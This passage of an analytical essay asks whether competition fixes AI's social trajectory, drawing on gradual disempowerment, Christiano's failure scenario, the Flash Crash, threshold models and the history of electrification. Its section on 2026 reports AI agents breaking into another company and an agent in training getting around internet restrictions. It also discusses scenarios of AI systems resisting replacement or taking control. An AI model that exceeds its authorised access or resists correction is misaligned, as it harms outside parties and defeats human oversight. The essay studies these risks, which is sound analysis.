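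The Aztecs' lack of carts is evidence against a fixed order of invention, but it is weaker evidence against the argument from competition. The Aztecs could manage without carts for centuries partly because none of their neighbours had any. AI companies study one another's models within days of a release, so if one company overlooks an opportunity, another will probably find it soon. The case for determinism in AI therefore depends much more on competition than on any natural order of discovery.

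### Technologies that people refused

People have turned down some technologies they could have had. The United States nearly gave up building nuclear power stations, and nobody has developed human cloning. Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, oil and gas generate electricity at a similar price. They say cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any real advantage, and has been feasible for only about a generation. Where a technology offered something nothing else could, restrictions failed. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years.

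From these cases they derive the rule that people can delay or regulate a technology that brings quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, but cannot forgo it. Drago points out that this is a much narrower claim than the one about the stream. He also thinks nobody could refute it, because whenever people refuse a technology, a determinist can say its advantages must have been too small.

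The rule would be testable if somebody measured the advantage beforehand. Economists have tried to do this for AI, but their estimates differ too much to settle the matter. On Acemoglu's figures, a country that refused AI would give up less than 1% of its productivity over ten years, which is not an overwhelming disadvantage. Refusal looks ruinous only if AI becomes far more capable, as Byrnes expects. The claim that incentives fix the outcome therefore depends on a technical forecast of how capable AI will become, which cannot be derived from the incentives.

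Barnett and colleagues argue for full automation with an example about cleaning. A person with a vacuum cleaner works faster than one without, but every room still needs a person in it. A manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. This explains why full automation would be so valuable if it worked, but it doesn't show that removing the last person is always profitable. The insurance office, for example, kept paying a person to check the AI system's work because mistakes were expensive. Barnett and colleagues expect such obstacles to disappear "in the long-run" but give no date.

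Drago's alternative is differential development, deliberately speeding up some technologies so that they arrive before others. His best example is solar power. Governments and investors paid for it when it could not compete with fossil fuels, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them, and it eventually became competitive on price. This is a good reply to the argument about nuclear power, because Barnett and colleagues treat a cheap substitute as a given, when people chose to create this one. Doing so took decades of subsidy, though, and there may not be that much time with AI.

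For AI, Drago wants developers to build systems that help people do their jobs before others build systems that replace them. He expects strong demand, because workers will pay to stay employable, and he thinks that a large number of individual customers would help developers improve such products quickly. He admits that the plan has a deadline. If too many people lose their incomes first, they can no longer buy the products. (Drago co-founded a company that makes AI of this kind, and Mechanize's essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs, so both sides are also advertising.)

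Drago finds the job advertisement revealing because an inevitable event would not need recruits. This is a little unfair to Barnett and colleagues, who say that people can change the date of automation and want it to come early because they expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth. But accepting that people can choose the date is a large concession, because the pace of automation affects how well a society can adapt. A society that automates most work over sixty years can rewrite its tax laws and retrain its young people along the way, which would be much harder in ten. People in the slower society might therefore live very differently from people in the faster one, even if both ended up with the same machines.

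Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that the essay treats humanity's poor record of cooperating as permanent. Countries and firms race largely because none can trust the others to stop. If people became better at making and verifying agreements, the incentives would change. He does not assume this will happen, and sees a contest between people who build tools for coordination and people who make human labour worthless. In his own research, he describes what he expects if the second group wins.

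### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, accept that competition is powerful and expect it to end badly. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as institutions stop depending on human labour and participation. It can happen without any AI system plotting against people or any laboratory making a sudden breakthrough.

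They begin by asking why firms and states serve ordinary people at all. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because firms and states need them. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending about 70%. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas are paid to supply it, and because she is paid for her own work. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order.

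AI becomes good enough to replace people in one role after another, and each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, run it all night and pay no payroll tax on it. A firm that insists on close human supervision may be too slow to compete. The shift from people to AI can begin before AI is good enough to do the work. A student who expects AI to take over translation has less reason to learn a language, and an agency has less reason to train her. The supply of good human translators then shrinks, which makes AI look better by comparison.

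As this goes on, the institutions need people less. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages loses much of its financial reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. If it also automates its police and army, it has less to fear from protest. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on oil revenue or similar income rather than on taxes, and so can ignore its citizens. They make a parallel argument about culture. In the past, a belief that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep such a belief in circulation without a healthy human community to sustain it.

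The obvious remedies can make people more dependent. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, this replaces lost wages, but citizens then live on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. AI companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising against the remedies that would cost them most.

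This would happen too gradually for anyone to date it. Elections would continue and output would grow. Wages might rise for years as the tasks that still needed people became more valuable, then collapse before automation was complete. People could also become richer while losing influence. If the economy grew tenfold while the share people controlled fell from all of it to a fifth, they would have twice as much wealth but much less say over what the economy is for. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford to live.

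The argument agrees with the boring-capitalism view about how fast AI changes society and through what channel, and disagrees only about whether the result is safe. It also poses a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to keep AI under control, because audits and cut-off switches are meant for systems that misbehave, and in this scenario every system could be doing exactly what its owner asked.

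The historical step is less secure than the economic one. Landowners needed serfs and planters needed slaves, yet they treated them brutally. Workers' usefulness protected them only when they could also leave, strike or fight, so losing it may matter less, or differently, than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. The argument also requires AI to replace people almost everywhere. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will keep moving to work that machines cannot do, firms and governments will still need them.

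### Christiano's and Butterick's versions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He proposed a two-part story in place of the picture of a powerful, malicious system suddenly defeating humanity, which he thought was probably wrong.

In the first part, which is slow, machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure. A school can measure test results much more easily than understanding, for example, so a powerful system may improve its results without helping its pupils. If this happened in every institution at once, society could get steadily worse while its statistics improved. In the second part, training might also produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, just as competition between firms or species favours those that expand. Such systems could eventually cause an abrupt breakdown.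 Ordinary adoption makes this sudden loss of control possible, as it does in the gradual route that Yudkowsky and Soares sketch.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to turn back. If they had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers, who would be doing nearly everything, could stop any attempt to replace them. This scenario requires AI systems that resist, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could be unable to turn back simply because they and their institutions keep following their incentives.

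In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick worries about the extinction of liberal democracy rather than of people. Butterick is a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in several lawsuits over AI, so he is hardly a neutral observer, but his argument assumes that AI works as advertised. He borrows an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Engineers at a Californian university developed a mechanical tomato harvester that worked extremely well but that only large growers could afford. Its success cut the number of tomato growers in California from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973 and eliminated some 32,000 jobs.

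Butterick expects AI to do the same to office workers. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI companies will make up for it with cheap or free goods, which he calls "goodies". He thinks the companies will probably hand these out themselves rather than pay high taxes. People's rights to basic goods would then come from private contracts instead of public law. An American who insults the government still gets her unemployment benefit, because the constitution protects her speech, but a company could cut her off. If the government later tried to regulate that company, many citizens would take the company's side.

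Both forecasts start from the fact that firms save money by replacing workers, but they disagree about who ends up in charge. Kulveit and colleagues expect the state to grow rich on AI and no longer need its citizens. Butterick expects it to grow poor, since income and payroll taxes supplied 84% of American federal revenue in 2023, and to lose its functions to AI companies. Who ends up in charge depends on who manages to tax whom, which is a political matter and does not follow from the savings.

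### Owners, voters and consumers

A natural objection to all of these accounts is that people would still own the machines, vote and decide what to buy, even if nobody needed their work.

Ownership is the most direct protection. If people own the AI companies, they receive the profits, however few of them work. Shareholders already leave almost every decision to managers and still receive their dividends, so delegating decisions need not mean losing the money. But most people own too little to live on, and what they own matters a great deal. Butterick argues that when a firm replaces its experts with a supplier's AI, its rivals soon do the same, so competition wipes out the firm's advantage and the supplier keeps much of the gain. A pension invested in ordinary companies might therefore lose value just when its owner needed it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's historical warning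 about the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs because the new fortunes grew so much faster than rents.

Consumers have influence only if they have money. In an article that Drago quotes at length, Barnett himself once estimated the chance that wages would fall below the level needed to survive at about one in three within 20 years, and two in three within 100. Mechanize's answer is redistribution. It argues that the rich must have less political power than people suppose, because they would prefer lower taxes and smaller welfare programmes, yet such programmes are usually the largest item in a government's budget. This is a reasonable inference about present-day democracies. Drago replies that these states still need their citizens, and the dispute is about whether redistribution would survive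 without that need.

Much of the objection therefore depends on voting, and the evidence about voting is mixed. Pensioners are an encouraging case. Few work and fewer could fight, but governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. A sceptic can answer that workers support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old. The case cannot settle the matter, because no country has yet had an electorate in which hardly anybody's work was needed.

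Oil states are a closer comparison, and Butterick relies on them. Most are not democracies. He uses Venezuela to show that a democracy can fall. It was stable from 1958 until the 1990s, when Hugo Chávez paid for popular social programmes with oil money and used his popularity to end term limits and take control of the courts. Norway is harder for him to explain. It found oil in the 1960s, put the surplus into a public fund that now holds more than $2 trillion, and is still a robust democracy. Butterick answers that the money has made Norway's government less disciplined and has contributed to unemployment and to students dropping out. These may be real problems, but they are not the loss of democracy he set out to explain.

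Venezuela, too, was a democracy for decades while it lived on oil. Oil wealth led to different results in different countries, and much of the difference seems to have come from what their institutions were like when the money arrived. However, the comparison with AI has a serious limit. Norwegians and Venezuelans kept working, paying taxes and serving in the army after the oil money arrived, whereas AI might take people's place.

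Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues are themselves technologically deterministic. They include plenty of feedback that worsens the decline and none that slows it, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks this is poor sociology because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Depositors who expect a bank to fail, for example, can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, fear of unemployment could bring strikes, bans and new political parties long before AI had replaced most workers.

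Some resistance of this kind already exists, such as the local campaigns against American data centres. Kulveit and colleagues discuss countermeasures, including taxes on AI revenue and laws that require human oversight, but they regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because firms gain more from evading a rule the more it costs them, and a country that imposes it alone may fall behind the others. This argument is plausible for expensive national rules but less so for rules that many countries adopt together. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to doubt that events will follow any single path. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because he thinks the most damaging upheavals may come from conflict over AI systems that people expect but do not yet have.

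### What the laboratories did in 2026

AI companies are a test of how much freedom competition leaves companies, because they face strong rivals, know their own systems well and have often said that they would put safety first.

In February, Anthropic acted as a determinist would have predicted. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but that month it rewrote the policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the new policy, Anthropic's caution depends on its lead over competitors, which is very close to the effect Kulveit and colleagues say competition has on good intentions.

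OpenAI's conduct later in the year is harder to reconcile with the idea that competition fixes the outcome. In August, after its agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training had got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered its most capable models, and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within the scope that people had authorised (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).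 OpenAI's rivals went on releasing models during this period.

Barnett and colleagues could reply that their rule allows for delay and that a two-week pause is very short. This is fair, but it also means the rule predicts little about any period that a government or a worker might want to plan for. The September pause is a stronger counterexample because OpenAI set no end date. Even so, one company's restraint does not show that the whole industry can hold back, since customers can switch to competitors and researchers can change jobs.

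OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and the shelved release fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that the market would punish badly controlled AI. OpenAI already had another new model, GPT-6 Astra, to sell. The pauses in training look more costly, because they delayed future models as well as one faulty product, but a company whose agents have attacked another business must also think about lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers. Anthropic's own models had breached outside organisations during tests, so it had similar reasons when it suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, six months after weakening its pledge.

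Caution and self-interest would have led to the same choice in each of these cases, so the cases cannot show which one was responsible. A more informative case would be a company that held back a reliable and profitable model for a year, without a scandal forcing the decision, and kept its place in the market afterwards.

The pauses count against the simpler idea that competition always pushes a company to go faster. Competition gave OpenAI reasons both to release its next model and to withhold it, and which were stronger depended on what its agents had done that summer. Someone who knew in January only that the laboratories were racing could have predicted Anthropic's change of policy, but would also have had to foresee the break-in to predict OpenAI's pauses.

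## Why individual incentives may not predict collective effects

An economist who knew exactly what every firm, worker and government wanted could still get AI's total effect badly wrong, even without surprises like the Hugging Face break-in. This is because people react to one another, prices don't reflect everything that matters, and some of what will matter hasn't been discovered yet.

### One person in a crowd

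The classic demonstration that reactions matter is an imaginary riot in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978). One hundred people are milling around a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. Thresholds differ because people differ in how much they want to riot and how much they fear arrest, which becomes less likely as more people riot. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 have joined.

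If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the same man still breaks the window, but nobody will be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

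Suppose F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share rioting after t rounds. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. An economist who knows only the average threshold can't solve this equation, because she needs the whole distribution.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, but Granovetter found a similar jump when thresholds followed a bell curve. He kept the average threshold at 25 and gradually increased the spread. Until the standard deviation reached about 12.2, no more than six people rioted. Just above that point, nearly everyone did. He also considered crowds of 100 gathering at random in a city with evenly spread thresholds. In more than half of these crowds, at most one person riots, because the crowd happens to lack somebody willing to go first or second.

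Granovetter meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice that depends on how many others have made it, including adopting a new technology. The insurance office in the earlier example considered only its own costs, but an office might also wait to adopt AI until its regulator is reassured by how many rivals have tried it, or adopt it sooner because rivals have cut their prices. Two countries with almost identical insurers could then end up with very different levels of adoption, and commentators would probably attribute the difference to culture or law.

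The people in this model are unrealistically exact, however. Someone with a threshold of 30 never moves at 29 and always moves at 30. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated people who make mistakes. In each round, a person takes part with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage already taking part, and m sets how strictly people stick to their thresholds. With m at 0.2, somebody whose threshold is ten points above the current level still joins about 12% of the time. People can also drop out again.

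Near Granovetter's critical point, random mistakes made the crowd easier to predict. With exact thresholds, about a quarter of the simulated groups of 100 reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With mistakes, practically every group reached full participation within 25 rounds, because someone always joined by mistake when participation would otherwise have stalled. Groups of 1,000 needed only ten rounds, while groups of ten stayed unpredictable. In other cases, mistakes made groups harder to predict. Some that would reliably have done nothing now erupted without warning, which Macy and Evtushenko suggest may help to explain surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

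These are simulations, and nobody has measured the thresholds of real firms. Still, they suggest that some parts of AI's future are easier to predict than others. Millions of firms are deciding whether to use AI, and many will try it for odd reasons, so the general strength of the incentive may be a decent guide to how many eventually adopt it. The few leading laboratories are more like the group of ten, where one unusual decision can change the result for everybody.

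### The Flash Crash

Financial markets are a good place to look for such effects because traders' incentives are unusually clear and exchanges record every trade. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff at two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints their summary.

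Traders were nervous that day about Greek government debt. The volume of orders to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks 500 large American companies, had fallen by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the fund had combined manual trading with more careful programs and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

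High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly, probably bought the first contracts. They avoid holding large amounts for long, so they soon began to sell, often to one another. Their selling raised the trading volume, so the fund's program, which followed volume, sold even faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The E-Mini's price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

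At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price steadied and then rose. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel their orders.

Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms' own safeguards switched off their systems after a large price move so that staff could find out what was happening. This was sensible for each firm, but when many of them withdrew at once, some shares had no serious buyers left. Orders went through at placeholder prices that firms had posted only because they were required to quote a price. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the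 exchanges later cancelled the extreme trades.

On 10 June the SEC (2010) approved circuit breakers for individual shares, which required exchanges to pause trading in a share if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. The rules first covered companies in the S&P 500, and the SEC extended them to many more in September. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the agency approved a further mechanism in May 2012 to block trades after large, sudden price moves, along with changes to the rules for halting the whole market.

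This episode gives considerable support to people who fear AI. No program had to malfunction or pursue a hidden aim for the crash to happen, and testing any one of them alone would probably have missed the danger. The crash also casts some doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that organisations can control AI with automatic cut-offs, because the firms' separate cut-offs made the fall in individual shares worse.

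People who expect AI to stay under control can point out that a shared cut-off worked in five seconds, and that regulators had new rules in place within weeks. But the recovery depended on exchanges' power to stop all trading in a contract and cancel trades afterwards, and nobody has that power over a whole economy. The crash is also little evidence of whether an AI system would seek power, since the programs involved followed fairly simple trading rules.

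### Costs outside the price

The insurance office saved $8 a claim when each error cost it $200. Suppose each error also costs the customer $1,000 in delays and unpaid repairs, which she never recovers. With errors in 5% of claims, customers lose an average of $50 a claim. The office still buys the system, because the $50 does not appear in its accounts. An economist who looked only at the office's incentives would correctly predict the purchase but could easily mistake a loss to society for a gain.

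Prediction is still possible with externalities of this kind. A researcher could survey the customers and estimate their losses. If a court then made the office pay for those losses, an error would cost it $1,200, well above the $360 at which it breaks even, and it would go back to processing claims by hand. But the researcher has to know where to look. In a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that people had long expected chatbots to affect mental health, but that it is much harder to predict which effects will appear and to work out how to avoid them.

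Some harms appear only when many people make the same choice. Narayanan and Kapoor think that competition in law and scientific research is so strong that AI's productivity gains feed arms races with little benefit to society. For example, if AI lets both sides in a lawsuit produce three times as many documents for the same money, neither gains an advantage and the judge has three times as much to read. Shared suppliers can also cause this kind of harm. If most insurers buy their claims software from one company, a single flaw can affect all of them on the same day. Each insurer counts its own errors but has little reason to consider how much its purchase adds to the risk they share.

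An AI company's incentives can also lead it to take more risk of a disaster than the public would want. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of an accident that would cost other people $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion, because it can't lose more than it owns, however strict the courts are. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the market will punish badly controlled AI, since the market protects paying customers much better than bystanders. But the calculation depends on the assumed 1% risk, which can't be derived from economics.

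Externalities can also be good. An insurer that published the results of checking 600 claims would save its rivals a lot of testing and receive nothing for it. So we can't tell just from knowing that prices leave out some effects whether AI's total effect will be better or worse than market prices indicate.

### Knowledge nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason for doubt in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover later, since anyone who could describe a discovery in full would already have made it, so nobody can predict the part of history that depends on future discoveries. Popper was criticizing thinkers, including Marxists, who believed they had found laws of historical development. He would probably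 have criticized Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil's image of humanity as a stream running to the valley floor for the same reason.

Even an economist who knew exactly what firms paid for translation and programming in 2010 could not have worked out from those prices how modern language models would be designed or what they would do well.

Popper accepted conditional social predictions of the kind economists make, such as that firms will buy more of something if its price falls. People can also expect a discovery without knowing its content. In 1880 a chemist might reasonably have expected somebody to find a cheap way of making aluminium, as Hall and Héroult did six years later. Popper's argument is therefore much stronger against detailed forecasts than against forecasts of a general direction.

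Friedrich Hayek, an economist who shared many of Popper's views, thought economists could predict patterns but not particular events, because the relevant facts are scattered among millions of people. In his 1974 Nobel lecture he compared their position to that of someone watching a ball game between people of roughly equal skill. To predict the result, the observer would need to know the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment. Nobody can collect those facts, but someone who understands the game can still say what kinds of things will happen in it.

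Pattern predictions can be very useful. Nobody forecast a crash for 2:45 p.m. on 6 May 2010, but the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had already installed a safeguard against that kind of cascade. However, a pattern prediction is useful only if it rules something out. "AI will have large effects" fails this test because it is compatible with almost any future. The insurance example leads to a prediction that passes, because it could turn out to be false: firms will automate tasks where mistakes are less costly first.

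### What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by normal

By September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed that many readers took "normal" to mean dull or predictable. They replied in the guide that powerful technologies, from cars to social media, have regularly had social effects that nobody predicted, because those effects emerge from complex interactions between technology and people. They called AI's social impact three to five years ahead "anyone's guess", even if AI's existing capabilities only became more widely used. The popularity of AI companions had surprised most observers, while AI manipulation of elections, which many people had expected soon, had not happened.

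They recommend resilience, the ability of institutions to notice unexpected harms and respond quickly. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about how to prepare for an industrial world but would have wasted time trying to predict electricity or computers. They also think that users change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, while institutions are harder to forecast. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

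In the same guide, they expect 2027 to look much like 2025. This can be consistent with "anyone's guess" if the slow pace is a pattern in Hayek's sense and the particular effects are not. Their confidence about safety is harder to reconcile with "anyone's guess", because someone who can't say what AI will do to society within five years is in a poor position to rule out the worst. They answer that people will have many chances to intervene as they deploy AI. But they concede that their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction", so its reassurance depends partly on people taking those chances.

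In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell says that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, offer few specific arguments about what AI will do to society. He proposes comparing language models with markets and bureaucracies, which also process more information than any person could and can likewise operate without regard for the people they affect. He cites the statistician Cosma Shalizi's provocative 2010 claim that the Singularity, the moment when technological change becomes impossible to predict, had already happened in the industrial revolution. If Shalizi is right, the precedent for "normal" technology is a long and violent upheaval. Farrell offers no forecast of his own, and he thinks the social sciences are not yet ready to make one.

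### What follows from not knowing

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (March 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen used unpredictability as an argument for going ahead with AI. He wrote that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", without radical technological change, and he expected AI to end that. He argued that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what would follow, and that nobody is in a better position now. He recommended radical agnosticism because he considered every specific long-run scenario unlikely, including extinction, and thought a detailed argument for any one of them should not impress people very much.

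Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He imagined astronomers spotting a huge alien starship heading for Earth. People wouldn't find it comforting that nobody knew what to expect. He thought people had made the same mistake about timing when they assumed powerful AI was far away because they didn't know when it would arrive.

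Alexander is right about the logic, though he makes Cowen's case look simpler than it was. Cowen also thought that the quiet period was ending anyway and that refusing AI would therefore not bring safety. Their real disagreement is about what to believe by default. Cowen treats extinction as one remote scenario among many, but that depends on how he divides up the possibilities, so counting scenarios won't settle the disagreement. "An AI system kills everyone with an engineered virus" is a single scenario, while "people lose control somehow" covers thousands, as does "things turn out reasonably well somehow."

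Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% and an optimist puts it at 0.1%. Both then accept a one-in-ten chance that they have misunderstood how AI and society interact, and both think the risk in that case would be 10%. The pessimist should lower their estimate to about 90%, and the optimist should raise theirs to about 1%. Emergent effects should therefore make both less certain, but they do not by themselves make catastrophe more likely. How far each should move depends on the 10% risk estimate, which neither Cowen nor Alexander has a reliable way to determine.

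In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such numbers because a precise percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. They also argue on democratic grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine even if they disagree, and that a forecaster's private judgement is not such a reason. This is a good objection to a law that would be justified only if the risk were above, say, 5%, but a weaker one to taking the risk seriously, since a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess, namely that the risk is small enough to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help across a wide range of probabilities, which works as long as such policies are strong enough for the worst case.

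### A predictable ending

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody can foresee how events will unfold, but they deny that this makes the outcome uncertain. In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky compared the problem to a game against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. An amateur can't predict its moves, because if he could, he would play as well as it does. He can still predict that he will lose. Yudkowsky's argument is close to Popper's point about discoveries, but he concludes that because the opponent is stronger, we can predict the result even though we can't predict the moves.

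The comparison shows that we can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. But people are confident about Stockfish because they know that it plays to win and have seen it beat strong players many times. They have no such record for superhuman AI, and the two sides dispute whether its aims would conflict with ours. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas people start with all the power stations, chip factories and armies. A strong player with an extra queen can beat a better opponent. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a large enough gap in ability would overcome any head start, and that firms may give up much of our advantage by letting AI run more and more of the economy.

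Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in the guide that extra computation gives a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting political events, where trained teams with simple tools can already get close to the limit of what anyone could predict. If so, an AI system planning to take control would have as much trouble predicting Granovetter's crowd as people do, and misjudging one person's threshold could ruin its plan. Alexander answers that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so we have no reason to expect them to be near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology. Even if they are right, a more capable AI system may not need to see far ahead, because it can respond faster and better to whatever happens, as Stockfish does when its opponent makes a strange move.

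Yudkowsky and Soares's other comparison, the ice cube in hot water, depends on small differences not affecting the outcome. In Granovetter's crowd, a difference of one person decides the outcome, but in Macy and Evtushenko's large groups such differences stop mattering. Yudkowsky and Soares need the development of AI to be like the ice cube, and so do Barnett and colleagues, who are equally sure of a very different ending. Each camp's claims about the route and the end are coherent, but neither can assume that the details won't matter. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that control is as difficult as they think, and Barnett and colleagues have to show that competition is as strong as they think.

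The possibility of extinction changes which responses to a given risk are reasonable, even if it doesn't change the size of the risk. Resilience depends on recovering from failures and learning from them, as the SEC did when it wrote new rules after the Flash Crash. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious failure with superhuman AI to kill everyone, so no one could recover or learn from it.

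## What electricity and the internet show

People can learn from small failures with AI only if change comes slowly enough, and the argument that it will is mostly historical. Narayanan and Kapoor cite electricity and the internet, as does Hanson.

A historical case can establish that a mechanism exists. If factory owners had to redesign their buildings before electric motors paid off, then reorganisation can hold back a good technology for decades, and a forecaster should look for the same delay in AI. Several cases together also give a rough range of speeds, but they don't give odds because they weren't chosen at random. For example, writers on AI often choose electricity partly because the economic historian Paul David documented it unusually well.

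The category of "general-purpose technology" is also loose. Economists have applied the label to waterwheels, railways, lasers and even the factory system. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, worry that history may have been too short for so many separate revolutions.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) estimated how long 31 technologies took to reach each of 139 countries after their invention. The average was 41 years, close to the 45 years that *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found with fewer technologies. Newer inventions generally arrived much sooner.

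| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

These figures support the view that AI will spread faster than electricity did. But they measure when a technology arrived, which can be long before people use it heavily or profit from it. Developing countries that have adopted a technology use it, on average, about 53% as intensively as rich ones. The lags also depend on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although electric taxis ran in New York in the 1890s. Similarly, generative AI reached much of the world within months of ChatGPT's release in 2022, but more than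 60 years after researchers built the first neural networks.

### Why factories waited for electricity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of electricity. Thomas Edison had opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, yet in 1899 only about 3% of American homes had electric light. In *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) estimates that electricity drove about 5% of factory machinery in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and did not drive half until around 1920.

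The layout of a steam-powered factory explains much of the delay. One large engine turned iron shafts that ran the length of each floor, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners built several storeys high to keep the machines near the engine, and braced the walls to hold the shafts. To change one section, they often had to stop the whole plant. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor kept all these drawbacks and saved little except fuel. Many owners then tried group drive, in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a cluster of machines, but they often just added the motors to their existing equipment.

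The large gains came with unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Because power now came through a wire, owners could build light, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work and move materials straight through. They could also close one department to change it while the rest kept running. Devine (1983) points out in *From Shafts to Wires* that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and equipment. But unit drive made most sense in a new building, and an owner whose old mill still worked had good reason to wait, like the small insurance office that would need four years to recover its set-up costs.

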